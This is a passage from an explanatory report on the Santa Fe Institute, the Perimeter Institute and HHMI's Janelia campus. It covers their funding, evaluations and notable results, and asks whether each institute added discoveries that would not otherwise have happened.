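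The third step of the derivation holds only in large arteries, because in small vessels the pulse fades and friction dominates. The 1997 paper allowed for this, but argued that the large arteries would matter most. Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana showed in 2008 that this is strictly true only for an infinitely large animal. For mammals of real sizes, the model predicts an exponent of about 0.81, which fits the data worse than 3/4 does. The idea that supply networks limit metabolism may well be right, but the original model needs changes.

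### A field, breakthroughs and general laws

Outsiders have studied the institute but have not measured its effect on research output. Dillon spent a week there and interviewed 12 people, all of them members, for a Harvard project that had chosen it as an outstanding example. Li Vigni drew on 198 interviews across Europe and the United States, but his question was what kind of field complexity science is. Neither compared the institute's scientists with similar scientists elsewhere, the method Azoulay and colleagues used for the Howard Hughes institute. A University of Pennsylvania report ranked it 20th among science and technology think tanks in 2016, according to The Conversation's *Santa Fe Institute*, but the ranking is evidence only of its reputation.

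The institute created a field, though a loose one. More than a thousand students attended its summer schools between 1988 and 2010, and the world now has over 60 institutes for complex systems. Li Vigni warns against giving Santa Fe credit for all of them. Some are older, others ignore it, and the success of network theory probably explains much of the rapid growth after 2000. He also argues that complexity science never became a discipline. It has few degree programmes of its own, and most of its researchers still think of themselves as physicists, biologists or economists. Young scientists who spend a few years at such an institute may have trouble finding a permanent job, because they must persuade a physics department, for instance, that their work is physics.

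The institute's record of breakthroughs is more modest. El Farol gave physicists a new kind of problem to work on, and the metabolic theory gave ecologists a way to make predictions from body size that they still use and argue about. Both count as breakthroughs, but neither is nearly as important as the transistor or the sequencing of DNA. The metabolic theory does fairly well on the deletion test. In his book *Scale* (2017), West recalls that he was already working on the problem, as were Brown and Enquist, when the institute introduced them. Without it, a particle physicist and two ecologists from different cities might never have met.

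The Santa Fe Institute has not found general laws of complex systems. Kleiber's pattern is older than the institute, applies to one kind of system and is not exact.

### What visits can do

Two people can find out in a short visit whether they should work together. Reed and Arthur needed only two weeks at the economics workshop to see that there was something worth pursuing. This fits Catalini's finding in Paris that physical closeness matters most at the start of a collaboration. Visitors' universities keep paying their salaries, so the institute can reach a thousand people a year for less than many laboratories spend on a few dozen groups. Visitors also take ideas home. The founder of the complex systems institute in Barcelona and the director of the one in Lyon were both external professors at Santa Fe. According to Li Vigni, such an institute needs little more than office space and computers.

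Visits are much worse at keeping work going. In its early years the institute tried to organize permanent networks of researchers around topics such as immunology and how proteins change shape, but German reports that none of them really became established. The metabolic theory succeeded because West, Brown and Enquist met more often than ordinary visitors do. West describes meeting the other two nearly every week, which was possible because Los Alamos and Albuquerque are each about an hour's drive from Santa Fe.

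Residence also gives people time. As a professor at Berkeley, Crutchfield was so busy that he met his Berkeley colleagues mainly at conferences on the other side of the country. He moved to Santa Fe because he could do research there full time. But the institute's residents can't test their theories in the building, whereas a theorist in Cambridge could walk down the corridor and ask someone to try an experiment. Crutchfield also found that many biologists could not see the point of his questions.

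In 2001 members disagreed about whether to hire more residents and offer tenure. Supporters expected longer and better collaborations, while opponents feared that the institute would become rigid without a constant flow of new people. The Perimeter Institute, founded for theoretical physics in 1999, chose a large resident staff. Santa Fe still relies on visitors, which suits a subject where the main difficulty is finding the right person in another field but would not have suited Perutz, who needed 22 years, a workshop and a steady supply of crystals.

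## The Perimeter Institute, 1999 to the present: an institute for theoretical physics

The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, has no laboratories, and its scientists study gravity, particles and quantum computing with little more than blackboards and computers. Unlike the Santa Fe Institute, which relies on visitors, Perimeter has a large resident staff. Theorists can gain from an institute only through the people there or through having more time, whereas a biologist may also benefit from its microscopes or workshop. Perimeter is therefore fairly close to a test of the value of gathering talent by itself.

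### The founding gift and the first recruits

In 1999 Mike Lazaridis, who had become rich from Research In Motion, the company that made the BlackBerry phone, decided to fund an institute to speed up breakthroughs in theoretical physics. He gave C$100 million, which the Perimeter Institute describes as a third of his wealth at the time. Research Money's *Perimeter Institute donation may pave way for golden era in Canadian philanthropy* adds that two of his colleagues gave C$10 million each. All three gave company shares, which the institute's board could sell when it chose. Howard Burton, a physicist who had written to Lazaridis while looking for a job, became the first director.

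The founders planned to host about 40 scientists at a time, for stays ranging from a few months to renewable five-year terms, according to Physics Today (2000). Perimeter would offer no permanent posts, but scientists could get tenure through joint appointments with nearby universities. Research began in 2001. The institute later dropped the rule against permanent posts and now has tenured professors of its own.

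Lazaridis shared the cost with the federal and Ontario governments. Henderson (2016), in *Perimeter Institute's research and social impacts get glowing review in KPMG report*, puts the institute's income up to 2016 at C$496.2 million. Lazaridis had given C$150 million of this, the federal government C$139 million and Ontario C$126.6 million. Henderson notes that most of the money had not gone through the scientific peer review that other publicly funded organizations face.

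Perimeter's most unusual policy was to hire people who disagreed about fundamental physics. Einstein's theory of gravity and quantum mechanics each work extremely well, but physicists do not know how to combine them to describe the centre of a black hole or the beginning of the universe. In string theory, particles are vibrations of tiny strings, while in loop quantum gravity, space itself consists of tiny separate pieces. Researchers in the two fields compete for the same few jobs, and many departments hire from only one of them. Perimeter's first recruits included Rob Myers, a string theorist, and Lee Smolin, a co-founder of loop quantum gravity. A founder who cannot tell which approach is right has good reason to back several, although this helps only if someone can eventually find out which is right.

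### What theorists get from an institute

Perimeter's main benefit to its researchers is probably time. Its professors teach little and do not have to apply for grants, according to *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021) by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that helps to fund the institute. Postdoctoral researchers choose their own problems, whereas at a university they often work on whatever a professor's grant covers. The institute also pays for computing specialists, about 300 talks a year and visits by about 1,000 scientists. It puts recordings of the talks online, so physicists elsewhere get some of the benefit without moving to Waterloo.

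In the department's survey, 90% of the Perimeter professors who replied also named the mixture of fields among their colleagues as a reason for joining. Experimenters work nearby at the Institute for Quantum Computing, which Lazaridis set up at the University of Waterloo in 2002. They test ideas from Perimeter, and Perimeter's theorists help interpret the results. Half of the quantum institute's professors who were surveyed said access to Perimeter had helped attract them.

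If theorists today gain as little from having good colleagues nearby as the German physicists Waldinger studied, Perimeter mostly gives them time, which a funder could provide at their own universities. The case for a separate building is stronger if its residents write papers together that they would not otherwise have written.

### The 2017 evaluation

The federal government gave Perimeter C$50 million for 2012 to 2017 and had to evaluate what it got in return. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG carried out Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017). Most of the report's evidence on performance came from an evaluation that KPMG had completed in 2016, which Perimeter had commissioned under its funding agreement. Both reports were favourable, but the second adds little independent support.

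For the earlier report, KPMG had surveyed researchers, students, partner institutions, teachers and the public, and interviewed donors and eight members of Perimeter's scientific advisory committee. For the 2017 report it interviewed only seven more people: three senior managers at Perimeter, two members of its board and two officials in the part of the department that handled its funding. KPMG conceded that the interviewees might be biased, but thought the problem minor because it could check their opinions against documents and the earlier surveys.

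| Who answered | What they said about Perimeter | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | It had made Canadian research capacity in their field better or much better | 83–100%, depending on the field |
| Researchers | It had improved Canada's reputation in their field | 83–100%, depending on the field |
| Researchers | Their own research was better because of their affiliation | 55–71%, depending on the area |
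| Researchers | It attracted master's and doctoral students of the highest international calibre to a great extent | 71–81%, depending on the level |
| Students and postdoctoral researchers | It provided a very high level of research training | 75–86%, depending on the area |

The highest figures measure reputation and recruitment more than discovery. If a physicist moves from Princeton to Waterloo and writes the same papers there, Canada's capacity and reputation improve, but physics gains nothing, so A and E are equal in the formula for net contribution. The researchers' answers about their own work come closer to measuring the difference between A and E, and they are less impressive. Depending on the area, between 29 and 45% did not say that Perimeter had improved their research. Those who did were judging a benefit they had received and might want to keep.

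KPMG also applied the deletion test by asking its interviewees what would have happened without Perimeter. They thought others would have done good work, but in a more scattered way. However, these interviewees ran or funded the institute, and KPMG did not look for rival groups close to the same results.

KPMG could not find a fully comparable institute, so it compared administrative costs instead. These were between 21 and 38% of spending at Perimeter, depending on what is counted, compared with 20 to 27% at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and 25 to 55% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is about 120 times as large. Perimeter therefore does not look wasteful, but the comparison does not cover its research.

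KPMG also credited Perimeter with raising C$2.56 from other sources for every federal dollar. Henderson's totals give almost the same ratio:

(496.2 − 139) / 139 = 2.57

This counts Ontario's grants and every gift since 1999 as money raised alongside federal funding. Lazaridis promised his first C$100 million before the federal government contributed anything, so federal money can't have attracted it.

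### Later evidence, and the institute today

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada did the next evaluation itself and was franker about the difficulties. It warned in 2021 that many of its interviewees ran the programme or benefited from it, and that it could not easily trace particular discoveries to its own grants. It also had better data, which showed that 4.7% of Perimeter's papers were among the world's most-cited 1%, compared with 2.2% of all Canadian papers in physics and space science. In 2019 Canada had the highest share of such papers of any country, but would have come fourth without Perimeter's.

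Those citations are good evidence that Perimeter's physicists are excellent, but they may have been so before they arrived. Leaving their papers out of Canada's total assumes that without Perimeter they would have written nothing, or written it abroad. Many of them quite likely would have written the same papers abroad, in which case Perimeter added to Canada's output but not to physics as a whole. To separate Perimeter's effect from the physicists' own ability, the department would have had to follow the same physicists before and after they moved, as Chandra and Xu did for life scientists. The department did recommend that Perimeter develop better ways to track its effects on experiments and private companies.

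Marcela Carena, a particle physicist, now leads the institute. Perimeter Institute's *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement* lists 27 research professors, 20 more shared with Canadian universities, 70 postdoctoral researchers and 78 doctoral students. That year 1,306 people applied for postdoctoral positions, and 15 new postdoctoral researchers arrived. Almost any institute this selective would have a good publication record. Perimeter's professors also lead work elsewhere, and in August 2026 the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Explores Defects in Physics* (2026) named one of them, Jaume Gomis, head of a new research collaboration.

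Ontario has promised Perimeter C$36 million over three years to 2027, and the federal government has promised C$34 million over five years to 2029, according to the institute's *Summary of Operating Costs*. That is C$12 million and about C$7 million a year, compared with C$10 million a year from each government from 2007 to 2022. The institute could survive without either government's money. Its accounts show C$468.6 million in investments (Perimeter Institute, 2025), 13 times what it spent in the year to July 2024. Drawing 4.5% a year would provide about C$21 million, more than half of its current budget. No single funder can close Perimeter overnight, the way Paul Allen closed Interval.

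### Which results came from Perimeter

Several of the best-known results associated with Perimeter's physicists are older than their jobs there.

| Field | Result | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum gravity | Loop quantum gravity | Elsewhere, before Smolin joined |
| Particle physics | A shortcut for calculating particle collisions, 2005 | Princeton, just before Freddy Cachazo joined |
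| Particle physics | Using black holes to look for new particles | Begun elsewhere by Asimina Arvanitaki and colleagues, continued at Perimeter |
| Quantum information | The standard way to describe quantum error-correcting codes, 1997 | California, before Daniel Gottesman joined |
| Quantum information | Proof that error correction need not get ever more expensive, 2013 | Perimeter |
| Cosmology | A much faster search for radio bursts | Perimeter, for a telescope that a larger group built |
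| Strong gravity | Models and software behind the first image of a black hole, 2019 | Perimeter, within a collaboration of more than 50 institutions |

The shortcut for collisions has had the widest use in particle physics. To predict how often particles will scatter in a certain way, theorists calculate a number called an amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability. Traditionally, they draw every way the collision could happen and add up the contributions. For gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, the number of drawings grows quickly. There are 220 for two gluons turning into four and more than ten million for two turning into eight, although most of the terms cancel.

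Ruth Britto, Cachazo, Bo Feng and Edward Witten found a way to build large amplitudes out of small ones.

1. Shift the momenta of two of the particles by an amount that depends on a complex number z, while keeping the total momentum the same. The amplitude then becomes a function of z.
2. This function becomes infinite only at values of z where the collision splits into two simpler collisions, with a real particle passing between them.
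3. If the function also shrinks to zero for very large z, a standard theorem gives the original amplitude, at z = 0, from those infinities alone.

The result is

A = Σ A₁ × (1/P²) × A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the amplitudes of the two simpler collisions, P is the momentum that passes between them, and the sum covers every allowed way of splitting the collision. Repeating the process leads down to collisions of just three particles, which are easy. Physicists have used this method and related ones to predict what they should see at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva.

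All four did this work at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so Perimeter deserves no credit for it. Cachazo moved to Perimeter later in 2005. In 2013 he and two others there, the postdoctoral researcher Song He and the doctoral student Ellis Yuan, published another widely used set of formulas, which treat gluons and gravity in closely related ways. Perimeter at least brought the three together, though Cachazo would probably have found good students at Princeton too.

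Gottesman's record divides in the same way. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which small disturbances can corrupt, so engineers use error-correcting codes to spread each protected qubit over many physical ones. In his doctoral thesis, he worked out the mathematical language that researchers now use to describe most of these codes. In earlier schemes, longer computations needed more physical qubits for each protected one. At Perimeter in 2013, he proved that this ratio could stay fixed if codes with certain properties existed, and others later showed that they do. Few people were working on the problem at the time, so without him the result might well have taken several more years.

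Perimeter's work on radio bursts is the easiest to credit to the institute. These bursts are brief flashes from outside our galaxy, which astronomers first noticed in 2007. Electrons in space slow down low frequencies more than high ones, and the delay is proportional to

D / f²

where f is the frequency and D depends on how many electrons the signal has passed. A Canadian telescope called CHIME listens between 400 and 800 megahertz, so the lowest frequencies lag four times as much as the highest. A flash of a few thousandths of a second can reach it spread over several seconds. Nobody knows D in advance, so computers have to try thousands of values as the data come in. Perimeter researchers wrote software that made the search 100 times as fast. By 2021, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reported, CHIME had found over 1,000 bursts, and all other telescopes together had found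 79. The telescope's design deserves part of the credit, since it can watch a large area of sky at once.

### Quantum gravity without experiments

None of this is what Lazaridis most hoped for. Perimeter has contributed useful methods and observations, but it has not transformed fundamental physics. After 25 years, neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity has any experimental confirmation. The energy at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong is

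E = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

where ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects, c is the speed of light, G is the strength of gravity and a GeV is a unit of particle energy. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, so it falls short by a factor of nearly a million billion.

Some critics think that physicists' habits are also to blame. Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), which he wrote while at Perimeter, that fundamental physics had stalled since the 1970s, partly because universities hired young people who followed the dominant approach, string theory. Housing rival approaches together is an obvious remedy. Sabine Hossenfelder, a former postdoctoral researcher at Perimeter, argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that theorists with no data to guide them judge theories by their beauty. An institute full of theorists may make this worse, because colleagues'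 approval is the main sign of success there.

Defenders can reply that physics is often slow. Experimenters found the Higgs boson 48 years after theorists predicted it, and detected gravitational waves about a century after they were predicted. But in both cases experimenters knew from the theory what to look for, and neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity has yet led to such a definite prediction.

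The subject seems to limit progress more than the institute does. Princeton, Cambridge and many other places have organized theorists differently, and none has produced a confirmed theory of quantum gravity either. Perimeter's own fields share a building and a management, but the institute has done best in those where theorists could be proved wrong, for example by a telescope observation, a mathematical proof or an older calculation that had to give the same answer. In quantum gravity, its theorists can rule out ideas that contradict themselves or known physics, but several others remain.

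Where experiments are scarce, adding theorists may produce new theories faster than anyone can rule them out. Alignment theory may share this risk. Rivals in the same building can at least point out each other's mistakes. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada described the camps at Perimeter as highly cooperative in 2017, but did not measure whether that cooperation had changed anyone's mind or research.

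The best argument for gathering theorists is that they are cheap and can move quickly when data arrive. Perimeter spent C$20.4 million on research in the year to July 2024, much less than a large telescope or accelerator costs. Its specialists in gravity and cosmology were ready to help when the black hole and radio burst data came in. Their readiness is a good reason to keep theorists in close touch with experiments, but a weaker reason to add more of them in quantum gravity, where nobody knows when such data will come.

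## Janelia, 2001 to 2026: a biology campus designed from earlier successes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) was already paying about 300 leading biologists at their own universities when it decided in 2001 to build a research campus. The Janelia Research Campus opened in 2006 beside the Potomac River in Virginia. Its planners had studied several admired laboratories, above all Bell Labs and the Cambridge Laboratory of Molecular Biology, and tried to turn their common features into rules. "Every idea we have here, I can tell you who we stole it from," the first director, the geneticist Gerald Rubin, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*.

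Rubin and O'Shea recall that the alternative in 2001 was to fund 60 more scientists at universities. The two plans would have cost about the same. Around the time Janelia opened, HHMI spent $470 million a year on just over 300 university scientists, or roughly $1.5 million each, so Janelia's annual budget of $80 million would have paid for about 50 more. Rubin told Harvard Magazine that the $500 million construction cost could have funded another dozen, presumably if HHMI had invested the money and spent the returns.

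Judging by the results of Azoulay and colleagues, those 60 scientists would probably have done very well. In the formula for net contribution, M is what the same money would have bought otherwise, so it is unusually high for Janelia. To be worth its cost, the campus had to do things that another 60 excellent university laboratories would not have done.

### From admired laboratories to rules

Rubin thought American biology had three gaps, according to HHMI's *Putting Janelia on the Map* (2011). Top scientists managed research instead of doing it, university departments got in the way of work that crossed fields, and hardly anyone took on very long projects. The planners also thought too few people built new research tools. The table shows the rules they adopted. It draws mainly on Janelia's published profiles of the laboratories the planners studied.

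| Rule at Janelia | Where the planners had seen something similar | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No more than six people in a group | Cambridge, Bell Labs and the Carnegie embryology department in Baltimore | Groups need each other's help |
| Group leaders do experiments themselves | Cambridge and Bell Labs | Experienced scientists keep using their skills and teach younger ones |
| Internal funding only | Cambridge and Bell Labs | Nobody has to fit research to a grant |
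| No tenure | Carnegie, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Germany | New people keep arriving |
| Expert staff and equipment that all groups share | Cambridge, Bell Labs and Carnegie | A small group can do many kinds of experiment |
| Tool-builders work beside biologists | The Cambridge workshops come closest | Builders quickly learn whether a tool works |

Rubin justified the limit of six by arguing that people can have meaningful dealings with only about 20 others. A member of a group of 20 has 19 colleagues, which leaves room for one outsider, while a member of a group of six has room for 15 outsiders. The exact number is doubtful, but the argument explains why HHMI cared about the size of groups rather than the size of the campus.

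The planners found a less obvious argument against tenure at the European laboratory. Nearly all its group leaders have to leave after nine years, however good they are. People there believed this reduced rivalry, since nobody could win a permanent post by outdoing a colleague.

Early plans for Janelia were bolder than the terms it later offered. In Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004), Rubin promised scientists six years without having to publish anything. He wanted ideas with a 20% chance of success, and said that if someone brought him an idea with a 90% chance, he would send them away to think of something more adventurous.

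HHMI did not copy its two main models exactly. Rubin expected people to stay for 10 or 15 years, which would not have been long enough for Perutz's work on haemoglobin. Bell Labs had thousands of engineers to develop its discoveries into equipment, while Janelia at first had nobody to do this. Denrell's objection also applies to the choice of models, since all of them had done well.

### Choosing neural circuits and imaging

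Construction began in 2003, before anyone had decided what the scientists would study. The architects therefore designed laboratories that were easy to rearrange, and a hall large enough for a tractor trailer in case someone needed a huge instrument. According to Janelia's own history, Rubin held workshops in 2004 to find an important problem that crossed several fields and that university laboratories could not easily tackle.

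HHMI chose to study how circuits of neurons process information and to develop imaging, including new microscopes and software to analyse the pictures. The planners judged that both fields had too little support for their potential, and each needed the other. Neuroscientists could record a few cells very precisely with electrodes, but they could not watch thousands at once or trace how they were connected. Microscope builders needed biologists to tell them what was worth imaging.

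Janelia's tool-builders had demanding users in the same building, much as PARC's engineers did when they used their own computers. Janelia Research Campus's *Janelia Turns 10* describes one pair. Harald Hess, a physicist, developed an electron microscope that could image a whole piece of brain in very fine detail, and Michael Reiser, a neurobiologist, used its images to work out how flies see. Hess called Reiser the "perfect customer". Hess could concentrate on the microscope because others prepared the samples and analysed the images.

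### What the founders learned

By 2019, when Janelia had more than 350 scientists, Rubin, the campus director, and Erin O'Shea, the president of HHMI, had looked back on its first 12 years. They were judging their own institution and had little reason to invent problems, so their account of what went wrong is probably more reliable than their view that Janelia had been highly successful.

They found that they could recruit excellent scientists without offering tenure, and that having tool-builders near users sped up the work, as they had hoped. But a group of six could invent a tool without being able to make it reliable enough for other laboratories. So in 2008 HHMI added project teams, in which full-time specialists develop a promising tool or method from one of the laboratories for wide use. A project scientist runs each team, with advice from group leaders and senior managers.

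The planners had foreseen part of this, imagining projects of "1,000 person-years", or 100 people working for ten years, that would grow out of pilot studies in the small laboratories. Such projects turned out to need different staff and management. Janelia Research Campus later described five large projects with about 60 people in all. HHMI had in effect copied Bell's research department and then found that it needed some development engineers as well. Focused research organizations, the temporary nonprofit teams of the 2020s, have a similar purpose but usually no permanent campus.

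Project teams also gave careers to people who would have had trouble finding them at a university. A protein engineer who spends years improving somebody else's invention may never be the lead author of a famous paper. At Janelia such people could still earn good salaries. Three-quarters of the researchers with six-figure salaries were not group leaders.

Rubin and O'Shea also learned that they could rarely change how people worked after hiring them. Someone who preferred to work alone or to run a large group usually kept that preference. They concluded that Janelia had to describe its culture plainly and recruit only people who actively preferred it. This selective hiring makes the effect of the rules harder to judge, because cooperative scientists might have cooperated anywhere. An institute that copied the rules but hired conventional professors would probably get a different result.

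Even suitable scientists drifted towards ordinary academic habits unless managers pushed back. They increasingly protected programmes that were going well, made sure they got individual credit, and took fewer risks together. The ban on tenure may have made this worse, because nearly everyone at Janelia eventually needs a job elsewhere, usually at a university that wants papers on which the applicant is the main author. HHMI tried to reduce that pressure by letting the best departing group leaders compete to keep its support at their next university, and by giving the others money for the transition.

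To keep the campus from staying in the same research areas indefinitely, HHMI limited each area to a fixed term of 15 years. Janelia would eventually have three areas, with one ending every five years and a new one, chosen by open competition, replacing it. Rubin and O'Shea argued that if Janelia succeeded in an area, other funders would support it and it would no longer need the campus. If Janelia had failed after a reasonable time, they thought HHMI should give up on the area. They set the end date in advance because they did not think anyone could recognize the right moment to stop.

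They claimed that Janelia passed the deletion test, noting that HHMI's university scientists did not generally deliver tested tools or take on large joint projects. But they admitted that it would take another decade to see how much the tools mattered, and that even then the tools would be hard to compare with discoveries from university laboratories. Two of Janelia's best-known products give a better idea of how strong the claim is.

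### The GCaMP sensors

When a neuron fires, the calcium inside it rises by as much as 20-fold in under a thousandth of a second. GCaMP is an artificial protein that glows green when this happens. It combines a rearranged fluorescent jellyfish protein with two other pieces, calmodulin and M13. Calmodulin binds calcium and then attaches to M13, which changes the surroundings of the light-emitting part and makes it glow more brightly. Scientists give neurons the gene for GCaMP so that the cells make the protein themselves, then watch them through a microscope.

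Junichi Nakai and colleagues in Japan made the first GCaMP, a calcium-sensing protein, in 2001, five years before Janelia opened. Janelia Research Campus acknowledges that groups on three continents worked for about 15 years to make such proteins useful for brain research. Its own contribution began when Loren Looger's laboratory there produced GCaMP3 and shared it with hundreds of scientists. They wanted an even better sensor, and a project team called GENIE set out to develop one.

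The team's method was systematic, as Janelia Research Campus' *Genetically-Encoded Neuronal Indicator and Effector (GENIE) Project* (2015) explains.

1. Use the known structure of the protein to choose places where a change might help, and make versions with one change each.
2. Put each version into neurons growing in a dish, make them fire with an electrode and measure how brightly and quickly they glow.
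3. Combine the best changes and test the combinations.
4. Try the best sensors in living flies and mice.

GCaMP6, which the team published in 2013, came out of nearly 500 such changes. Its signals were seven times as strong as those of earlier versions, according to Janelia Research Campus. In late 2010 the team could test about one version a day, so 500 would have taken 16 months. In 2015 the materials cost about $30 to make a change and $6 to test a version. Most of the cost was labour, and the work was repetitive and would have done little for a young university scientist's career.

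By 2019 other scientists had cited the three main GCaMP papers over 3,600 times, and Addgene, a nonprofit that stores DNA and sends it to laboratories, had distributed more than 4,800 copies of Janelia's GCaMP genes. Addgene's *HHMI, Janelia Research Campus* now lists 68,254 requests for DNA from Janelia's whole collection of 778 items, which Addgene has shipped to 64 countries. GCaMP6 is clearly a breakthrough by the standard of later use. It does less well on the deletion test, because other groups were improving calcium sensors too, and without Janelia neuroscientists would probably have got an equally good one some years later.

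The team has since used the same method on a larger scale. Janelia Research Campus' *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025) reports that the team screened more than 9,000 versions of a sensor for glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. The sensor's inventors had by then moved to the Allen Institute, another research organization, but the team kept working with them. Work on a tool could therefore continue at Janelia after its inventors left, which matters because nearly everyone there leaves.

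### Maps of the fly's nervous system

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The first was the Cambridge laboratory's map of its worm, which has only 302 neurons. In 2009 eight Janelia laboratories and two visiting scientists began working towards one for the fruit fly, with $1.8 million for the first 18 months, according to HHMI's *What's in a Brain?*

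Hess's microscope was one of the main tools. A beam of charged atoms shaves a few nanometres off a block of brain tissue, the microscope photographs the fresh surface, and the cycle repeats. Imaging just the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that handles vision, took three months. Software then follows each neuron from one picture to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

The first map of a whole adult fly brain appeared in 2024. A consortium led from Princeton traced it from images that Davi Bock's group had taken at Janelia, though news reports sometimes credit Janelia with the map itself. Bock called the imaging "an only-at-Janelia kind of project" in Technology Networks' *Unlocking the Secrets of Brain Organization*, and said it had needed more than 20 people. He was not a neutral judge of his own group's work, but the consortium's reliance on his images is good evidence that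 they were hard to get elsewhere.

In October 2025 Janelia and its partners released a map of the entire central nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons (Janelia Research Campus, 2025). The map includes the connections between the brain and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings much as a spinal cord does. Scientists can now follow a possible path from the eye to the muscles in a single animal. The map does not show which neurons are active or when, so scientists still need sensors such as GCaMP to find out what the circuits do.

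The fly maps probably pass the deletion test more easily than GCaMP6. Another group might have started a similar map, but few funders would have paid 20 people to prepare and photograph a fly's brain for years before anyone could use the result. Much of the benefit also goes to outsiders, so it counts in G. Nobody has measured how much time these maps and sensors save, but if they save time in thousands of laboratories, Janelia could be worth more than the 60 university scientists even if its own scientists made fewer discoveries.

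### Betzig's microscope

Janelia Research Campus counts one Nobel laureate, Eric Betzig, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize for a way to see details smaller than ordinary light microscopes can show. Light blurs every glowing molecule into a spot about 200 nanometres wide, and neighbouring spots merge. Betzig's method makes only a few molecules glow at a time, finds the centre of each spot and repeats this thousands of times to build up a picture. The error in locating a centre is roughly

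s / √N

where s describes the spread of the spot, typically about 100 nanometres, and N is the number of light particles the microscope collects from it. With 400 of them, the error is only 5 nanometres.

Janelia contributed almost nothing to this work. Betzig had published the principle in 1995, after leaving Bell Labs. In 2005 he and Hess, who had also worked at Bell, built the first such microscope in Hess's living room in California. They then used it at the National Institutes of Health with the cell biologist Jennifer Lippincott-Schwartz, and their paper appeared in August 2006, two months before the campus opened. HHMI had already recruited Betzig by then and deserves credit for recognizing the ability of someone who had spent years outside research, but the prize reflects whom it chose to hire, not the campus's effect on his research.

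All three later worked at Janelia. In 2016 they contributed to a study of the endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside cells that biologists had thought was partly made of smooth sheets. Their microscopes showed tightly packed tubes instead. Lippincott-Schwartz has said that reviewers of the paper also asked for electron microscope images, which Hess could quickly provide. The planners had wanted this kind of help, though these three had learned to work together a decade earlier.

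### The turn of June 2026

By 2022 Janelia had two research areas under the new rules. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, which began in 2019, covered how the brain produces thought. 4D Cellular Physiology, which began in 2022, covered how cells work together in organs and tissues. Janelia's *About Us* said the campus planned to develop each area for roughly 15 years, which would have taken the two areas to about 2034 and 2037.

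In June 2026 HHMI announced that Janelia would concentrate on a small transparent fish called *Danionella* and on an AI system to help scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments and interpret data. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that Janelia would also close both research areas and phase out work on rodents. Six to eight rodent laboratories had to shut, while Janelia offered others the chance to switch to the new work. Fly and zebrafish research would continue in order to develop methods for *Danionella*, but managers would not say for how long.

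The scientific case for the fish is fairly strong. Zebrafish are transparent only as larvae, but *Danionella* stays transparent as an adult and has no bone over the top of its brain, so scientists could in principle watch every neuron of an adult animal while it behaves. Janelia's researchers can already record much of the activity in a larval zebrafish, which has about 80,000 neurons. An adult *Danionella* has about 650,000, roughly four times as many as the male fly. With Harvard and Google, Janelia's researchers have also recorded a larval zebrafish's brain activity and then mapped the wiring of the same animal. They would now need to do the same with a larger and less familiar fish.

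It is still a gamble. Biologists recognized *Danionella cerebrum*, the species they mainly use, only in 2021, and they have far fewer tools for it than for mice. They often have to hold the fish still to image its brain, but Janelia wants to study fish that swim freely. Janelia is likely to go from about 10 scientists working on *Danionella* to 100 or more, according to Michigan Public's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). O'Shea said she would be ecstatic to understand a single complex behaviour, such as swimming in schools, within ten years.

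Outside neuroscientists disagreed about the plan. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford, who studies the fish, thought neuroscience relied too much on mice. Kenneth Miller of Columbia, who had not heard of *Danionella* before, thought it sounded like the right animal for learning how a nervous system produces behaviour. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington was dismayed that HHMI would put so much into a niche subject of uncertain value while other scientists were struggling for funding.

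Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, defended the closures by applying the deletion test. He called the investigators in both programmes "first-rate", but thought others would do the work if Janelia did not. HHMI gave the heads of the rodent laboratories about three years to finish their work and find new jobs, and planned to give each an extra $1 million for the move.

Two of the scientists who had to leave told McMurray that they felt betrayed, and both asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. One, a group leader in the neuroscience programme, said that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken" and that four or five years was enough to set up experiments but not to publish them. The other said they no longer trusted HHMI because it could change its mind at any moment.

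### Renewal and trust

HHMI may not have broken any contracts. Group leaders had renewable five-year appointments, and *Lead a lab at Janelia*, a recent call for applicants from Janelia Research Campus, offers "up to" ten years with a review after five. Someone who had been there for five years would have spent about eight there by the time the laboratory closed, longer than many grants last. Few universities would give a departing scientist $1 million.

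But people had accepted Janelia's unusual terms partly because HHMI had promised to be patient. They gave up the chance of tenure, could not apply for outside grants and put off publishing to attempt something difficult. Each of these makes a scientist a weaker candidate for a university job if the work stops early. The rules meant to free them from academic pressure therefore made an early closure worse for them than it would have been for ordinary professors. The $1 million helps with equipment and salaries but does not make up for the papers they have not had time to write.

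The closures also conflict with HHMI's reasons for the fixed term. In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea argued for setting the date in advance because nobody could tell at the time when an area had stopped needing Janelia. Seven years later, managers made that judgement about one programme halfway through its term and another only four years old. HHMI does not seem to have chosen *Danionella* through the open competition it had promised. Matthew Lovett-Barron of the University of California, San Diego, one of the few scientists who study the fish, told McMurray that the announcement came as a surprise.

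The argument for acting early is still good. If Rubin is right that others would do this work anyway, waiting until the 2030s would have meant Janelia spending a large part of its budget on research that failed its main test. The drift he and O'Shea described in 2019 also suggests that people in established programmes rarely volunteer to stop. Managers who can never close a programme before its end date will sometimes have to fund a mistake for 15 years.

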